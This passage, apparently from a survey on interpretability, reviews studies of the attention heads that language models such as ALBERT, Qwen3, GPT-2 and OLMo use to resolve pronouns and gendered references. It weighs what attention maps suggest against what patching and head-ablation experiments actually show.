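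Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of sentences. Choosing a pronoun for a nurse is a different task from working out which person a given pronoun refers to, so the two may well need different heads. But the interventions also differed. Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs, while Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights.

A further experiment supports the idea that the tasks differ. Chintam and colleagues trained ten of the located heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On a general test of stereotypes called CrowS-Pairs, this reduced bias by 4.8%, while training ten random heads made no difference. On Winobias, it reduced bias by only 0.9%, compared with 1.9% for the random heads. The heads that matter for choosing a pronoun were thus no better a place to reduce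 bias in sentences about two people. (These were Winobias sentences in which grammar settles the antecedent, whereas Vig and colleagues used the type that depends on meaning.)

### When the link to the antecedent comes last

Studies of gendered pronouns cannot easily separate understanding a sentence from knowing a stereotype. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used sentences in which gender does not identify the referent, such as "Paul tried to call George but [he] wasn't successful". Changing "successful" to "available" changes the referent from Paul to George. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two names in its place.

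The study used ALBERT, a model similar to BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, so head 8, for example, has the same matrices in each one. The largest version chose correctly for both endings in 31.5% of the 200 sentence pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The main analysis covers the 58 pairs where the model also got a grammatical version of the sentence right.

For each head, the researchers took its query, key, value or output from the run with "available" and put it into the run with "successful". Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer. Together they suggest a route with three stages:

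1. Heads 8 and 11 move information from the last word to other parts of the sentence. In one example, the comma was an important stop.
2. Heads 45 and 53 add this information to the vectors at the two names.
3. In the final layer, head 60 attends from the masked pronoun to one of the names, and the model predicts that name.

Head 60 is the head a reader would look for on an attention map, and the map correctly shows it attending to "Paul". But by then, other heads have already added information implied by the last word to the representations at the two names. Swapping head 60's keys at the names had a large effect, which is consistent with that information having reached those positions. Head 8's attention to a comma would look like an attention sink or a meaningless pattern on a map.

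In the control sentence "They tried to call George but [they] weren't", the verb alone shows whether the masked pronoun is plural, and the information went mostly straight from the verb to the pronoun instead of passing through the rest of the sentence. ALBERT can therefore reach the same answer by different routes, depending on the clue. In another control, replacing "available" with its synonym "accessible" changed nothing, so the heads do not simply react to any change of word.

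Yamakoshi and colleagues changed one place in the model at a time, which they note can miss heads that do the same job as others. They are also cautious about calling the result a "situation model", a mental picture of who is doing what, because ALBERT could be relying on simpler associations between words.

### A circuit for plural pronouns

Dang and colleagues examined a similar question in Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder released years after GPT-2. Their prompts include "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model can continue with "them" or "her". If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" makes much less sense, since people do not normally wave at bikes. The researchers patched activations from the "bike" run into the "sister" run and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. They wrote 300 prompts of each type and kept only those where the model predicted the plural.

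The attention block in layer 23 was the only one with a direct effect on the output. Its heads 12 and 13 (L23H12 and L23H13) had the strongest effects. From the last word, "at", both heads attend to "Mary" and "sister", with more weight on "sister". In the "bike" prompts, L23H12 attends to "Mary" instead. Dang and colleagues call these *pronoun selection heads* because they attend to the people the next pronoun will refer to.

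Patching the query at the last word, "at", did not affect the prediction, while patching the keys and values at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them". The query is apparently the same in both prompts, and the difference lies in the keys and values. The attention map could suggest that the query differs, because the last word seems to pick out the right people.

This agrees with the ALBERT result, where the deciding information was also at the candidates before the final head attended to them. Part of this is unsurprising because "sister" and "bike" are different words, so their keys and values would differ in any model. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values in each layer. If neighbouring heads share a set, as is usual, patching the keys and values changes both pronoun selection heads at once.

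The model is also more likely to prefer a plural pronoun the more one of these heads attends to the second person or object relative to Mary ($r = 0.78$ for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13). Dang and colleagues call this a direct reflection of the model's choice, which is too strong. They calculated the correlation over "sister" and "bike" prompts together. The two groups differ on both measures, which could produce a high correlation even if attention and preference were unrelated within each group. Replacing only the attention weights, as in the Winobias experiment, would be a better test.

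### Where the plural comes from

To find out what shapes the values at "sister", the researchers patched the paths from earlier heads. Some heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 had an effect, and L17H9 had the largest. From the last word, this head attends to all of "Mary and her sister". When "bike" replaces "sister", its attention stops at "her". With "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister".

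This pattern matches the model's behaviour well. In Dang and colleagues' statistical analysis, replacing "and" with "with" reduced the preference for a plural pronoun by 67 percentage points when the prompt contained two names. They therefore call L17H9 the *plurality formation head* and suggest that it determines which people form a group and passes this information to the pronoun selection heads.

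L17H9 may form plurals, but the attention pattern behind its name does not explain the measured patching effect. That pattern starts at "at", while the patched path ends at "sister". A decoder cannot pass information back to an earlier position, so nothing that L17H9 writes at "at" can reach the value vector at "sister". The effect must depend on what the head does at "sister" itself, which is a different row of its attention map.

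L13H6 has the most recognisable attention map. It links "her" to Mary and "he" to John, and when the researchers added "them" to the prompt, it attended from "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". Patching L13H6 changed the prediction by about 25%, less than patching the pronoun selection heads did.

However, this comparison was a poor test of coreference. "Her" refers to Mary and "he" refers to John whether the sentence continues with a sister or a bike, so the two runs barely differ in what L13H6 seems to track. Patching the head at "her" would have no effect, because the runs are identical up to that word and a decoder does not look ahead. The study found considerable effects only at the changed word and the last word, and the neat attention lines start from other words.

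The 25% therefore measures how much L13H6 matters for choosing between a singular and a plural. The head may matter more for something else, such as determining whose sister John waved at. Testing that would require two prompts in which a pronoun has different antecedents and the correct continuation differs as a result.

Similar heads appeared in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT-2 medium, and the attention patterns also held for a second sentence template. The researchers did not test whether these heads can do the task without the rest of the model. Changing a late MLP also strongly affected the plural pronoun, but they do not know what that MLP does.

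### Finding the heads without a map

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) identified the relevant attention heads without using attention maps. They studied whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for someone after the text mentions another person. In a typical text, the first sentence calls a technician "he", the second calls a customer "she", and the third is "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." The model has to choose between "he", "she" and "they". Models often get this wrong, though people almost never do.

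A model could find the answer by using the earlier link between this technician and "he", or a learned association between technicians and men. It could also answer wrongly by repeating the most recent pronoun, "she". The researchers expected the first two methods to use the same heads, since both connect a pronoun with an occupation. To find these heads, they swapped the order of the first two sentences and patched each head's output at the last position from one version into the other. They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads together on 50 new prompts and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads.

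| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In OLMo-1B, removing 11 heads reduced the number of correct answers from 47 to 8 out of 50. Random guessing among the three options would give about 17, so the remaining heads seem to favour a wrong answer, probably the more recent pronoun, rather than produce random answers.

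In Llama-8B, the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. Its heads also had fairly even patching scores, so the information may be spread over many of them. The method always produces a ranked list, so without the random comparison one could easily have called the top 11 heads Llama's pronoun heads as well.

The prompts in the head experiments were easier than average for these models. On the wider dataset, when the text included one other person, OLMo-1B was right only 42.8% of the time and Llama-8B 51.2%. The experiments therefore mostly show how the models succeed, and different heads could be involved in their many failures.

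Trinley and colleagues also looked for heads that copy a pronoun as a token. In OLMo-1B, removing 72 of these heads lowered accuracy by 0.36, from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads also lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 (from 23 correct answers to 45). The researchers conclude that two routes compete, and that blocking the copying route lets the model find the right person.

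Removing one Qwen head improves accuracy strikingly, but the explanation that this head copies the most recent pronoun is doubtful. In the example given for this test, the customer comes first and the technician second, so the most recent pronoun is also the correct one. A head that copied it would help on such a prompt, and removing that head should lower accuracy. The Qwen head clearly interferes with the answer, but it may do so in another way, such as by copying the *earlier* pronoun. Inspecting its attention map would be a sensible next step.

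A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that the heads in the table need not be tracking individual people. The researchers modelled each language model's choices as a mixture of three influences: the pronoun given for the person, the most recent pronoun and the stereotype for the occupation. The mixture's predictions were close to the models' probabilities, with similarity scores of 0.915 to 0.995 out of 1. Leaving out the pronoun given for the person usually made little difference, and for OLMo-13B it improved the score from 0.953 to 0.975. When a model appears to recall the technician's pronoun, it could therefore sometimes be using a stereotype that happens to give the right answer.

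### What the maps showed and what needed a test

The heads that Trinley and colleagues removed are not in this table, because patching alone identified them.

| Head | What the map suggested correctly | What an intervention settled, or still has to |
|---|---|---|
| BERT 5-4 | It often links a mention to an antecedent | Still open: whether BERT's predictions depend on the link |
| GPT-2 5-10 | It links a pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype | Changing only its attention weights changes the continuation |
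| GPT-2 4-6 | It treats the two people differently | It supports the stereotyped reading while attending to the other person |
| ALBERT 60 | It links the pronoun to the name the model chooses | Earlier heads have already brought the deciding clue to the names |
| Qwen3 L23H12 and L23H13 | They attend to the people the next pronoun will refer to | The keys and values at the second person matter, and the final query does not |
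| Qwen3 L13H6 | It links pronouns to their antecedents | It has a smaller effect on the choice between singular and plural; its role in coreference is still open |
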